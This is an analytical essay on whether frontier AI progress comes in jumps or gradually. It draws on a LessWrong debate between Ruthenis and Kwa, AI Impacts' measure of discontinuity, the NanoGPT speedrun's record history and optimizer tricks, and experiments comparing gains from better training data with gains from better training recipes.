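# Sources of frontier AI progress beyond architecture, and whether they make progress gradual

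## The argument that many sources of improvement make progress gradual

Developers improve frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their day, in several ways at once. They redesign the neural network, find better text to train it on, buy faster chips, refine the training method and use more computation. Some forecasters infer from this variety that AI is likely to improve gradually. If progress is the sum of many separate improvements, no single discovery adds much to the total, so a sudden leap in ability is less likely than if progress depended on one idea. Such a leap matters for AI risk because it could help one company or state gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, according to *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system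 with roughly human ability at most kinds of intellectual work.

*Architecture* here means the design of the neural network, such as an LSTM (an older network that reads text one piece at a time) or a transformer (the design behind today's large language models). Architecture is one part of the *training recipe*, which covers everything in the training code other than the data and the hardware. The recipe also includes the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network as it learns) and various schedules and settings. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model.

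### The exchange between Ruthenis and Kwa

A discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, contains a compact statement of the argument. The discussion began with *A Bear Case*, which Thane Ruthenis posted on 5 March 2025. He predicted that language models would keep improving but would not reach AGI. At some point, probably in the 2030s, someone would find a different approach, which might be a slight change to the language-model architecture or something wholly new. By default, he wrote, everyone would die less than a year later.

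One reader objected that small improvements add up. Evolution produced human intelligence gradually, and a long run of adjustments to language models might likewise produce AGI. Ruthenis answered that evolution is a poor guide to invention. He argued that small changes to DNA can lead from any organism to any other through intermediates that can all survive. Training a neural network is similar, since the algorithm makes small changes to the network's numerical parameters and the error falls along the way. Technologies, he argued, have no common material like DNA that can be changed in this way. Nobody reached the aeroplane by modifying carriages, or the nuclear bomb by modifying TNT. Inventors search among separate designs with gaps between them, such as the one he saw between simple fully connected networks and transformers.

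Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, replied in the comments on *A Bear Case*. He did not dispute that there are gaps between designs, but he denied that they matter for the pace of progress: "A continuous manifold of possible technologies is not required for continuous progress." His argument has five premises.

1. Many kinds of improvement are possible, and they accumulate. Kwa's example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 changes had cut the training time fifteenfold. (METR (2026) treats the same contest as a place to compare the work of AI agents with human progress.)
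2. Each improvement is small once researchers have used up the easy ones.
3. Frontier AI has even more sources of improvement than the contest, because its developers can also change the training data and the hardware.
4. Most technologies never have a moment like the invention of the laser or the telegraph. AI could have one, but the history of technology gives little reason to expect it.
5. Scaling laws "somewhat" favour continuity. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), as a smooth function of model size, data and training compute. Kwa also named a consideration on the other side: small differences in loss can turn into large differences in *downstream scores*, the results that a model gets on tasks and benchmarks.

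Kwa thought a jump was possible, and later in the discussion he gave 50-50 odds that another big architectural innovation would change only the rate of progress. Ruthenis had already discounted scaling laws in his post. He accepted that they hold, but they describe perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, and he doubted that lower perplexity amounts to general intelligence or practical usefulness.

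### How small gains add up

Researchers often measure an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old recipe needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new recipe needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4. When improvements don't interfere with each other, their gains multiply. Twenty changes with a gain of 1.15 each give a total gain of about 16, reached in twenty small steps.

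In a different history, one change contributes a factor of 8 and five others contribute 1.15 each. The total is again about 16, but on a logarithmic scale the largest change accounts for three quarters of it. Progress has several sources in both histories but is gradual in only one of them. The number of sources therefore does little to show whether progress is gradual, and the argument depends mostly on Kwa's claim that the improvements are individually small. That claim is open to dispute, because MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations whose benefit grows with training compute, and only a small part to the many minor ones.

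His point about data has better support. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. Much of that fall may come from better data instead of new algorithms. Epoch AI also warns that these estimates are very uncertain and that some would shift by almost a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions.

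The timing of each source's contributions matters as well as their size. Kwa's argument resembles the case for spreading an investment over many shares, though he did not put it in statistical terms. Suppose that *n* sources each add an average of *m* per year to the logarithm of performance, and that each contribution varies from year to year with standard deviation *s*. If the sources vary independently, the total grows by an average of *nm* per year with a standard deviation of *s*√*n*, so the fluctuation relative to the average is *s*/(*m*√*n*). With sixteen sources, this relative fluctuation is a quarter of what it would be with one. The benefit disappears if the sources speed up together, which could happen if AI systems took over research on the recipe, the data and the chips at the same time.

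### Jumps and changes of slope

Whether progress has been gradual depends on what counts as a break in it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a *discontinuity* as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolating the earlier trend. The unit is time: how many years early did the new level arrive? AI Impacts (2019) gives the calculation, which amounts to

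size of jump = (gain since the last data point ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years that have passed.

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it, which is a matter of judgment. Because the measure subtracts the years that have passed, it would show no discontinuity if a technology made no progress for a century and then made up all the missing progress in a day.

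A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress with no jump in its level. Suppose the same technology is at 600 units and rising by 2 a year. After five years it reaches 610, as expected, but the latest model uses a new design that then improves by 6 units a year. Ten years later the technology is at 670, instead of the 630 expected from the old trend. With yearly measurements, the first year under the new design shows a gain of 6 units, or three years of progress in one, which is a jump of only two years. If nobody measures the technology for the whole decade, the next data point shows a gain of 60 units, or thirty years of progress in ten, and the formula gives a moderate discontinuity of 20 years. Sparse data can therefore make a slope change look like a jump. Slope changes and jumps also occur together in real cases. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) remarked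 that the new technology behind one of her jumps had mainly brought a new rate of progress.

### Designs, performance and effects on the world

Ruthenis came back with a further point. The best personal transport was once the horse and then the car, and nobody built the car by improving horses. A new technology often grows up away from the reigning one and replaces it. (He also withdrew part of his original claim, conceding that the space of ideas people can conceive might serve as the common material he had said technology lacks.)

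Kwa then separated two questions that the discussion had conflated. He agreed with Ruthenis that a technology often gives way to one with different origins. But he disagreed that the performance of a well-funded technology tends to jump, or its rate of improvement to change hugely. He wrote that early cars were only a little better than horses, and he counted only rockets as a real discontinuity among the examples Ruthenis had listed.

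The forecast in *A Bear Case* depends on a leap in performance. If AI progresses little for eight years and one innovation then leads to a takeover within a year, that year must contain about as much progress as the previous eight combined, which is roughly an eightfold rise in the rate. Kwa estimated that the rate changed by less than a factor of two around the arrival of the transformer. Assuming that a big innovation does come and that AGI arrives around 2033, he thought it more likely that a moderately different architecture would appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

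Ruthenis replied that he had been talking about designs. The dispute had started with the suggestion that small changes to the language-model architecture could turn it into a qualitatively different one, and he had denied that this was likely. He wrote that whether the new architecture would bring a sudden advance in ability was a completely different topic. He preferred to settle it by modelling AI directly, without comparisons to other technologies, and he declined to pursue it there. His account of how the exchange began is accurate, but it leaves the prediction of a takeover within a year undefended against Kwa's objection.

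He offered a guess about why performance can improve smoothly even when designs change abruptly. A new approach usually starts out promising in theory and bad in practice. People tinker with prototypes, and the new technology enters the market when it is slightly better than the old one. Buyers then see a small improvement, although the design is entirely different.

Smooth improvements in performance can still have abrupt effects on the world. A boat that improves a little every year will one year be able to reach the next island. In its review of AGI, AI Impacts argues that competition tends to soften the effect of such thresholds. Suppose that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and customers will get a much better gun at a much higher price. The speed of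 guns jumps, but their value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument with little evidence behind it so far. The argument also works only where manufacturers know of the threshold in advance.

Gradual progress can still be fast. Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled the growth of AI from the compute that goes into it, expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Kwa ascribed to Ruthenis's scenario a pace of eight years of AI progress in a single year. By the formula above, that would be a jump of seven years, which is too small to rank as moderate on AI Impacts' scale.

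### Earlier positions

In *AI Architecture*, the economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar view by dividing AI into its ingredients: computer hardware, other hardware, data, architecture, parameter settings and hand-made software. He writes that algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as computer hardware, and that architecture, as only one part of algorithms, has probably contributed less. He still gives architecture some weight, because AI developers have repeatedly started over with new architectures, which suggests that the gains were worth having. However, his estimate is an average over decades, so it doesn't rule out one very large gain among many small ones. On that point he relies on the past record, and he judges recent advances to be within the usual range of "lumpiness".

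In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), written for AI Impacts, Katja Grace introduced a collection of reasons to expect a discontinuity near AGI and found none of them very compelling. She added that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the matter gave a substantial probability to one group or system suddenly taking over. AI Impacts likewise concludes in its review that large jumps are rare across technologies, that the arguments for treating AGI as an exception are weak, and that the question remains open.

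The other essay was *Takeoff speeds*, by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano (2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, and that version will already transform the economy. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten summary of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

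Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on AI risk, has long expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In 2008 he gave two main reasons. The first was that when an AI system can rewrite its own algorithms, each improvement helps produce the next. He thought this loop would either die out quickly or accelerate rapidly, because steady progress would require the returns on each improvement to fall at just the right rate. The second was that humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do. He took this as a hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, at which one small addition makes a system far more capable.

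AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees in those fields is weak evidence of how intelligence responds to direct effort. It also argues that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, though it grants that a quantitative model showing very fast growth would strengthen the argument from feedback loops.

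The image of the last gear also shows that Kwa's argument assumes each improvement adds something by itself, so that a system lacking a few of them is only somewhat worse. Most technologies seem to work this way, and Christiano's argument about a slightly worse AGI depends on it. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a chain reaction requires several advances together and nearly all of them yield nothing alone. If general intelligence were like that, AI could still jump to AGI no matter how many separate sources of improvement it had.

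## The NanoGPT speedrun: many small changes with data and chips held fixed

Kwa's example of many improvements adding up is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan runs on GitHub. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The training text and the chips stay the same from one record to the next, so nearly every gain comes from changes to the training recipe or from code that carries out the same recipe faster.

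### The rules

The contest began with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that re-creates the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. In May 2024 the program took 45 minutes on eight H100s to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, and Jordan made that loss the target. A model with this loss gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8% (e^−3.28).

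According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), a copy of the contest's documentation, contestants may not alter the stream of training or test text, or use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can add half an hour of preparation. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target. The rules allow anything else. An older copy, Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, includes a rule on model size (124 million active parameters per token) that later versions drop.

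Under the data rule, contestants can't replace the text, but they can choose how to divide it up. One later improvement trains on only the first 2,048 tokens of each document. An unofficial run in January 2025 went further and changed the tokenizer, the tool that cuts text into tokens. It took 2.77 minutes when the official record was 2.99.

### From 45 minutes to 81 seconds

METR reports that by March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. On a logarithmic scale, five records account for 59% of the progress up to January 2025, when the time was 2.93 minutes.

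| Record | Date | Time before and after (minutes) | Factor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 | Better encoding of word positions; tuned learning rate |
| 3 | October 2024 | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 5 | October 2024 | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 | New activation function, normalization and starting values |
| 9 | November 2024 | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 | Shortcut connections between layers; a limit on output scores |
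| 12 | November 2024 | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 | FlexAttention |

Most of the saving came from learning more from each token. Karpathy's program trained on 10 billion tokens, and by early 2025 the record-holding program needed only 0.73 billion. The time per billion tokens fell only slightly, from 4.5 minutes to about 4.

Progress was very uneven. Nobody set a record between 6 June and 4 October 2024. Then, in less than seven weeks, five new contributors joined Jordan, and together they cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 5.03 through many modest steps. Those weeks make up about 7% of the period up to March 2026 but contain more than half of its progress on a logarithmic scale.

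After January 2025 the record stayed near three minutes for about half a year. It then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months, mostly through the work of a hobbyist with no job in AI. The hobbyist's article, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), lists sixteen improvements with rough estimates of the time each saved, from half a second to four seconds (about 2% of a three-minute run). One reader commented that the contest had seemed saturated after its fifteenfold speedup, and that the new records were a reason not to read too much into such a slowdown.

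The latest step was smaller still, with three Yale students cutting the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, according to one of them (djdumpling, 2026). That makes the total speedup about 33 times.

### How some of the changes work

**Muon.** Most of a network's parameters are in matrices. After each batch of text, the training code computes a gradient for each matrix. The gradient is a matrix of the same shape, and each entry shows how a small change in the corresponding parameter would affect the loss. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, whereas Muon works on the matrix as a whole.

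1. It combines the new gradient with those of recent steps, which smooths out noise. Call the result *G*.
2. Any matrix can be written as *G* = *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain directions and *S* contains the strength of *G* along each of them. If a few strengths are far larger than the rest, the update changes the network in a few directions and barely at all in the others.
3. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes the strengths nearly equal.

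Finding *U* and *V* exactly would take too long. Muon instead divides *G* by its overall size to get a matrix *X*, and then five times replaces *X* with

3.4445 *X* − 4.7750 (*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315 (*XX*ᵀ)²*X*.

Each round replaces every strength *s* with 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 1 and 0.01 both end up at about 0.70. Jordan and his co-workers measured about 1.5 times better use of the training text, with less than 2% extra running time.

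Other contestants kept improving Muon after its first record. One set of adjustments cut the time from 24.9 to 22.3 minutes, and spreading the optimizer's work over the eight chips cut it from 15.2 to 13.1. A year later, a contributor noticed that *XX*ᵀ is symmetric and saved another second by computing only half of it and copying the rest.

**FlexAttention.** In a transformer, attention compares each token with the tokens before it. The early records used pieces of text 1,024 tokens long and compared every token with all the earlier ones in its piece. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so longer pieces soon need much more computation. FlexAttention is a tool in PyTorch, the software library the contestants use. It lets a programmer specify which comparisons to make and skips the others efficiently. With it, a contestant could train on pieces of about 64,000 tokens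 while comparing each token only with nearby ones in the same document. Five days later, another contestant cut the training time by a further 7% by starting with a narrow range of comparisons and widening it during training.

Some parts of a trained transformer do little more than retrieve information from the previous token, and attention is an inefficient way to do that. The hobbyist added a "smear module", which adds a small multiple of the previous token's representation directly to the current one. On average, the model learned to add about 7% of it. The change saved about 1.5 seconds.

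**The Yale students' change.** A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to the list. Part of what attention adds only repeats information about the token that is already there. If *y* is the output of attention and *v* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of this repeated part, the students' code replaces *y* with

*y* − tanh(*α*)(*y*·*v*)*v*.

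The code removes all of the repeated part when tanh(*α*) is 1 and none of it when tanh(*α*) is 0. The students first removed all of it in three layers and narrowly missed the target loss. They then let the model learn a separate *α* for each attention head, the unit that makes one set of comparisons, which added 36 parameters across six layers. This lowered the loss enough for them to drop 30 of the 1,440 training steps. On their test machine, the shorter run saved 1.6 seconds and the extra arithmetic added 1.1, so training finished about half a second sooner.

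### The arithmetic of many small factors

Kwa's figure of fifteenfold from 21 changes is an average factor of 15^(1/21), or about 1.14, per change. But the 21 records include Karpathy's original program, so there were only 20 steps, and the average is closer to 1.15. Many records also combine several changes (the twentieth has five), so the typical single change is smaller than that. The 77 records up to March 2026 likewise contain 76 steps, so the average for the whole period is 31^(1/76), or about 1.05, per step.

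The average gain per record fell steeply. After a change in the timing rules and a software update, the twenty-first record counted as 3.01 minutes. The next 56 records cut that to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 2.1, or about 1.3% per record, compared with 15% for the early records. This supports Kwa's premise that improvements become small once researchers have used up the easy ones.

On a logarithmic scale, the first step, from 45 to 31.4 minutes, accounts for about a tenth of the total speedup (ln(45/31.4) = 0.36 out of ln(45/1.43) = 3.45). With 76 equal steps, each would account for 1.3%, and a chart of them would look close to a straight line.

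The steps don't need to be equal for the chart to look smooth, as long as very large ones are rare enough. Suppose that the logarithmic gains are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which each further increase in size cuts the number of improvements that large by the same proportion. The largest of *n* gains then contributes on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

of the total. This is 18% for 20 steps and about 6% for 76. The five largest of 20 would contribute 58%. In the speedrun's first 20 steps, the largest contributed 14% and the top five 59%, so an exponential distribution describes them well.

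The outcome is very different if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that huge improvements are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the chance of a logarithmic gain above *x* falls in proportion to 1/√*x*. The total of many improvements is then on average only about twice the largest one, so a single discovery supplies roughly half of all progress. Adding more improvements does not change this, because a longer series is also more likely to contain an even larger one.

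The speedrun's records show no sign of such a tail, but they are too few to exclude it. If one improvement in a thousand were enormous, there would be a 93% chance of finding none in a series of 76. Kwa's argument depends on how often such improvements occur across all AI research, and a contest this small provides little evidence about events that rare.

### Kinds of ideas and where they came from

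METR used the AI system Claude Code to help sort the records by how much insight they required. Shallow changes include upgrading a library or adjusting a setting, and moderate ones use expertise to adapt a known method. Deep changes involve a novel idea, and a breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt. Shallow and moderate changes together produced about a 21-fold speedup, out of 31-fold overall. Since the factors multiply, deep changes and breakthroughs contributed only about 1.5-fold.

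This method probably understates the importance of big ideas, because it grades each record separately. The speedups from the record that introduced Muon and the two early records that refined it multiply to about 1.63, which exceeds 1.5, so some of Muon's benefit must count as shallow or moderate. FlexAttention raises a similar problem. METR points out that the tool is sophisticated, although the contestant mainly had to switch to it, since the hard work happened outside the contest.

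METR also traced the origin of each idea. Imported techniques sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ones by 3.0 and newly invented ones by 1.6. Muon was the only invention behind the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records relied on inventions. The total speedup of 31 times in 22 months is more than sixfold a year. This is faster than the underlying research advanced, because much of the speedup came from applying methods that other people had developed since 2019. According to METR, analyses by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both put the gain in computing efficiency since the original GPT-2 at about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

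Of the different parts of the recipe, architecture contributed most. Among the first 20 steps, those that mainly changed the network or its pattern of attention multiply to about 4.9 times, compared with 1.63 for the three Muon records. Architecture remains in first place when the later records are included, although METR notes that attention and parallel computing became more prominent in the middle of the contest, and the optimizer and low-level code towards the end. All these changes modified a transformer, and none of the record holders replaced it. (Four recent records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) uses the contest to test whether agents can reproduce earlier records.)

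### Larger models

Many of the changes also work on bigger models. The contest has a second track for a model of 350 million parameters, the size of GPT-2 Medium, with a target loss of 2.92. Trendshift's *AI prompts*, a later copy of the documentation, lists Karpathy's program at 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the recipe from the small track and finished in 29.3 minutes, nearly 12 times faster in one record. The small track was about 15 times faster by then, so most of the benefit carried over.

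This jump combined about twenty earlier improvements that nobody had yet tried at that size. On a chart of the medium track alone, it would look like a breakthrough. Small improvements can accumulate in one setting and produce a jump when someone applies them all at once in another.

The benefit was smaller at 1.5 billion parameters. By October 2024, the small track had improved about 3.5-fold. Jordan scaled up that month's recipe and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233. Training with Karpathy's own program had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Karpathy later wrote that many improvements to nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot, came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). Muon has spread furthest. METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two frontier-scale models, adopted it.

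Jordan accepts that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the limit on output scores. Other methods can fail in the contest but work at larger scale. The Yale students tried several optimizers that build up long-term averages and need more than the contest's roughly 1,500 steps to become useful. They suspected these might succeed on the medium track. A contest this small also can't show the full value of the innovations MIT FutureTech emphasizes, whose benefit grows with training compute.

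### Failed attempts and untried designs

The list of records leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can tell from it how much more effort a 1% gain takes now than in 2024. The Yale students worked through a couple of dozen ideas to save 0.6 seconds, and dropped about a third of them after a single run. One idea was to start training on short pieces of text and lengthen them later, which should have saved about three seconds. But each change of length required recompiling the program, which took longer than the time saved.

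The contest also encourages people to publish in small steps. A new record brings public credit, and a contestant who waits to combine several ideas may lose that credit to someone else. The same ideas could have appeared as fewer, larger steps if the contributors had worked in private, as AI company staff mostly do.

It is also hard for a new design to set a record. The Yale students concluded that a replacement for part of the recipe must beat something that experts have tuned for months, while an addition only has to help. RWKV-7, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens with one another, reached the target loss in 3,200 steps, about as many as the best transformer needed in November 2024. But its developer said its code was still inefficient, and the contest ranks entries only by time. A design that could eventually overtake the transformer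 might therefore not appear in the records while it was catching up.

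## Training data from 2019 to 2025: what better text contributed

The speedrun does not measure gains from better training data, one of the extra sources of improvement that Kwa credited to frontier developers. Developers use most of their text in *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Between 2019 and 2025, public collections of such text, called corpora, grew more than a hundredfold, and their makers became far more selective.

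### How developers make a corpus

OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenWebText, a public re-creation of that collection, holds only about 9 billion tokens. Curators of later corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and discard most of it.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the steps of this process by training the same models in the same way on differently prepared text. A crawled page arrives as HTML, so a program first separates the text from menus and formatting. Two extraction programs each raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points compared with training on the text files that Common Crawl supplies. Simple rules then discard pages that are in the wrong language, are repetitive or lack common words such as "the" and "with". Another program removes duplicates and near-duplicates,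 which makes the text more varied and gives the model less to memorize.

The most important step was filtering by a trained classifier. Curators train a small program to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text by their words and pairs of words, then use it to score every page and keep the best. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, depending on the details of the filter. A simple classifier worked best, and human ratings of quality were little help in choosing text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied the same steps to a sample of Common Crawl. The rules left 13% of the tokens, and removing duplicates and applying the classifier left 2.1%.

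Some curators then mix in selected sources such as Wikipedia, although the best of the four older corpora that Li and colleagues compared came from Common Crawl alone. Others add synthetic text, written by a language model. Nemotron-CC, a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, contains 1.9 trillion that a model produced by rephrasing web pages. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the model rephrased the worst pages once and the best pages in five styles.

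By 2025 curators were also testing their classifiers' examples before using them. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a model near the end of its training and trained it a little further on a mixture that included 30% candidate text. If the model's scores improved, they used the candidates as examples of good text for the classifier. One test took about 110 hours on an H100 chip, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. The resulting corpus has about a trillion English tokens, selected from the 15 trillion in FineWeb, the speedrun's corpus. On nine English tests, models trained on Ultra-FineWeb averaged 45.9%, while models trained on the same amount of FineWeb averaged 42.3%. A second round of training the classifier helped, but a third made the scores slightly worse.

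### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that separates the effect of better text from the effect of better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2, and the corpora range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of recipe and corpus, including all 49 pairings at one compute budget.

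Loss is a poor yardstick here, because a model predicts best the kind of text it has trained on. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They worked as follows:

1. They set five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and kept the tokenizer and the length of the text pieces the same throughout.
2. At each budget they varied the size of the model, and therefore the number of training tokens the budget could pay for, and picked the best size by the loss on unseen text from the same corpus.
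3. They scored the chosen models on OLMES, with at least three runs per point, and drew a curve of score against compute.
4. To find the compute-equivalent gain of a new corpus or recipe, they took a score that the old one reached and found the smallest budget at which the new one reached it.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain. Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times the recipe gain, which is the ratio of the two factors. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as recipes.

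They also gave yearly rates, including one for changing the recipe and the corpus together. Compounding each rate over the six years from 2019 to 2025 gives these totals:

| | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better data alone | 1.51 | 11.9 |
| Better recipe alone | 1.24 | 3.6 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 1.87 | 43 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 | 15.0 |

The measured joint gain is about a third of the 44 predicted by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. The error margins don't explain the difference. The joint rate lies between 1.49 and 1.65, which gives a total gain of 11 to 20, while even the lowest rates in the margins for data and recipes would give 26 when multiplied. However, Patel and Han think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than these margins, because they could do only limited tuning of each recipe's settings.

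This appears to conflict with another of their findings. In the grid of 49 pairings, a model that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each corpus explains 88% of the variance in scores. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. But additive scores imply that savings in compute multiply only if every combination improves with compute at the same rate. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 5 points with the old text and 10 points with the new. A recipe that adds 2.8 points is then equivalent to 3.6 times more compute with the old text (10^(2.8/5)) but only 1.9 times more with the new (10^(2.8/10)). Scores can therefore be additive even when savings in compute overlap. The remaining 12% of the variance may also reflect some interaction, although part of it is noise, since each pairing had only one run.

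Because the gains from the corpus and the recipe overlap, the share credited to each depends on which is counted first. The 2025 recipe contributes a factor of only about 1.25 (15 ÷ 12) when the 2025 corpus is already in place, while the corpus still contributes a factor of about 4 (15 ÷ 3.7) when the recipe is already in place. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied 92% of the joint gain if counted first and 52% if counted last.

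Kwa's argument depends on many improvements accumulating. These do, but at this scale their combined gain is much smaller than their separate gains suggest, because an advance in one source can reduce the gain from another. This overlap makes a jump from a single source smaller if the others have already improved, but it also increases the largest source's share of the total. Here the largest source is data, regardless of the order in which the improvements are added.

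The gain from better data was not steady. The Pile, a 2020 corpus that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText, so later corpora must account for more than the twelvefold gain. Patel and Han attribute the Pile's poor result partly to their tests, which measure little of what a model learns from patents. They also expect the Pile to overtake the much smaller OpenWebText in larger training runs.

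Patel and Han's compute budgets were tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Mohri and colleagues estimate that pretraining the largest models took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 million times Patel and Han's largest budget. Recipes may matter more at that scale. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on recipes made enormous training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into the chips' memory. Experiments that include only small runs don't measure that benefit.

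### Millidge's argument and the replies to it

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had predicted a result like this in August 2025. Forecasters usually attribute part of AI progress to growing compute and call the rest "algorithmic progress". Millidge argued that most of the rest comes from better data. His main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. By his account, its architecture and training set-up are practically identical to those of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, yet it performs far better.

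Millidge compared this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Millidge guessed that Llama 2 retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He offered little detailed evidence. As a check, he proposed running old and new training recipes on both old and new data.

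An older comparison fits his view. In 2024, Li and colleagues trained a standard 7-billion-parameter transformer on their filtered text. It beat the Llama 2 model of the same size by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the training compute.

Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, to be the strongest part of Millidge's case. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Such figures overstate the small model's efficiency because they leave out the compute used for the teacher. MIT FutureTech's rival explanation is that scaling up a few innovations looks like a stream of new ideas. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter but isn't sure that either fully works. As one piece of evidence for the role of data, it notes that models had recently improved without much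 growth in training compute.

Some readers also found support for Millidge in MIT FutureTech's paper. The innovations it examined left about a factor of three of an earlier estimate of algorithmic progress unexplained, and those readers attributed the remainder to data. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the paper makes no such claim. It measures progress by loss, which may miss much of the improvement in test scores that comes from better data.

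Hans Gundlach, the paper's first author, doubts that most progress comes from better data and thinks much of the gain comes from how developers use their data. His evidence is Karpathy's re-creations of GPT-2. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 with a tenth of the training tokens and the largest with less than a third. But OpenAI had probably trained on the same text about ten times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text, so a larger collection of the same quality would have saved much of the compute. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4. The number of passes is also a guess, and he thinks it could be off by a factor of three.

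Repetition can't explain Patel and Han's twelvefold gain, though, so the gain must come almost entirely from what the text contains. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which is less than one pass over OpenWebText.

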